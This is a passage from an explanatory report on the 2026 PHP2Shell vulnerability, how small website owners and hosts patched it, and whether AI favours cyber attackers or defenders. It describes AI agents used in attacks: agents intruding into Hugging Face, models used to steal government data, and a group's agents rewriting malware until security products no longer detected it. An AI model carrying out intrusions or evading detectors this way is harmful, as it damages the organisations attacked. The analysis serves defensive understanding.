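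Skilled attackers needed less time. *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026) reports that a researcher took about 19 hours to get into a deliberately unpatched server that held $2,000 in Bitcoin as a prize. A week after the patches, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government. Firewall owners may not know that their devices contain PHP, and may have to wait for the manufacturer's update.

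### What the owner of a small website could do

The owner of a small website could not fix PHP, and many operators had trouble even installing the fix. InfoQ reports that they spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked.

*PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects the advice given to website owners, who were told to ask their hosting company or the maker of their operating system for the update. Until it arrived, they could turn off some file-upload functions, which might reduce the risk for a few hours, but a PHP developer warned that only the update would solve the problem. They could also take the site offline, though they would lose any business it brought in.

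Some owners had to do nothing because their hosting company did the work. *Reclaiming the PHP2Shell* (Jadin, 2026) describes how Reclaim Hosting, whose customers include schools and universities, patched all its shared and managed hosting within a day. Customers on shared hosting could ignore the problem because the company had already removed old versions of PHP. The company upgraded managed sites that still used an old version, and their owners had to check that everything still worked.

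Customers who ran their own PHP on Reclaim's cloud service had to install the new version themselves by 27 October. Some missed the deadline even though they had access to the same patch as everyone else, and on 5 November the company was still updating their systems.

A small team can also work quickly if it has prepared. Deniz describes updating more than 300 websites in 24 hours. The team already had software to install the updates and a list of which PHP version each server ran. The post promotes the product that kept the list, but any accurate list would have saved time.

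Filters gave some sites temporary protection. Cloudflare blocked suspicious requests to the sites it serves. It also invited people to try to get past its rules, and according to Deniz, someone did.

Old versions of PHP were harder to protect because the regular patches covered only version 8.2 and later. For versions 7.4 to 8.1, PHP published source code changes that someone had to turn into working software. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 (15%) used versions that PHP no longer supports. The security company Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might not receive a patch.

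A coding agent could help the owner of such a site by rewriting its old code to work with a supported version. That would be a benefit of cheaper AI, but the owner would have to know that the site needed the rewrite and check afterwards that the shop or booking form still worked.

### Detection and deception

Since some flaws will stay unpatched, defenders also need to catch the intruders who use them. Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cyber conflict at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (2026) that AI will help with this more than it helps attackers. He describes defence as mainly detection and attack as mainly deception, since attackers have to avoid notice while they manipulate a system.

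He argues that language models are good at finding patterns in large amounts of data but poor at original deception. They make attacks faster without making them much more likely to achieve a particular goal. Defenders gain both speed and accuracy, and large organisations gain most because their networks produce more data to analyse.

His evidence in April included the GTG-1002 campaign, which relied on well-known tools and failed against most of its targets. He also discussed a small group that used Claude and ChatGPT to steal 150 gigabytes of data from Mexico's government. A month earlier, another group had used human hackers to steal more than 15 times as much. The amount of data is a crude measure of success, but the comparison suggests that AI had not made unusually large thefts possible.

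Maschmeyer's later article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, *AI in Cyber Conflict*, adds the case of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. They took 17,600 actions in four days, about three a minute. Hugging Face noticed them quickly with the help of its own AI agents, but this did not keep them out. It also had to analyse the break-in with Chinese open-weight models because the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked the work.

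The evidence from other cases is mixed. The exploit_agent system left traces that were easy to notice, as Maschmeyer would expect. But the Russian group GTG-20006 had agents rewrite its malware until security products no longer detected it. An agent needs little cunning if it can test each version against the detector and try again. Rehearsing against an analyst who is watching a live network would be harder.

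Ordinary defenders do little detection that AI could improve. A town that keeps no logs and has nobody to answer alerts gains nothing from better AI detection. Maschmeyer accepts this, and expects small organisations that cannot afford advanced defences to suffer most from AI-assisted attacks. He also expects AI to help unskilled attackers most and elite state hackers least. If he is right, AI increases the threat from criminals to a small organisation such as a clinic more than it increases the threat from states.

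Small organisations can still benefit from detection that someone else runs. Maschmeyer notes that security companies can train models on data from all their clients, so an attack on one clinic can help the company recognise the next attack. Specialists at New York's shared monitoring service removed an intruder from a county's systems in 37 minutes. Local governments that use such a service could benefit from improved detection without running a model themselves.

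He also recommends traps that make an attacking agent waste tokens. At current prices, the waste would hardly matter. If a trap doubled the length of GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on AISI's better-secured network, the cost would rise from $168 to $336. A trap is more useful as an alarm. Employees have no reason to open a fake database, so anyone who does is probably an intruder. A small organisation could afford such a trap, but it only helps if somebody responds to the alarm.

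### Why attackers may benefit first

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects AI to favour attackers in the near term and possibly defenders later. The National Academies advise the US government on science, but this report is a rapid expert assessment and makes no formal recommendations. According to the report, AI can easily speed up attackers' work, such as finding flaws, writing exploits and deceiving people. Defenders' work, such as checking alerts, coordinating teams and installing patches, is harder to speed up because a mistake can disrupt systems people depend on.

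This can leave a defender worse off even if AI speeds up both sides' technical work equally. Suppose a software maker releases a patch. An attacker needs ten days to work out an exploit from it. A hospital needs five days to test the patch, then waits another 20 days until it can take the system down to install it.

| Situation | Exploit ready after | Patch tested after | Further wait to install | Time exposed |
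| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI | 10 days | 5 days | 20 days | 15 days |
| AI makes exploit-writing and testing ten times faster | 1 day | 0.5 days | 20 days | 19.5 days |
| The hospital also installs within two days of testing | 1 day | 0.5 days | 2 days | 1.5 days |

Faster testing saves the hospital 4.5 days, while the attacker saves nine by writing exploits faster. Shortening the wait for downtime saves the hospital far more time than either of these amounts. That might require a spare server to take over during the update, or an agreement with doctors about when the system can be unavailable.

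The National Academies see restrictions on advanced models as a way to gain time for such changes, though probably not much. In the longer run, they think defenders could use AI continuously to search for flaws, install patches and watch for intruders, with an up-to-date picture of every system they own. Attackers would struggle to match this because they cannot see the whole network from outside. An organisation that needed a day to find out whether it used PHP does not yet have that picture. Its hosting company may already have one for the website, but somebody still has to make one for the machines in the organisation's own building.
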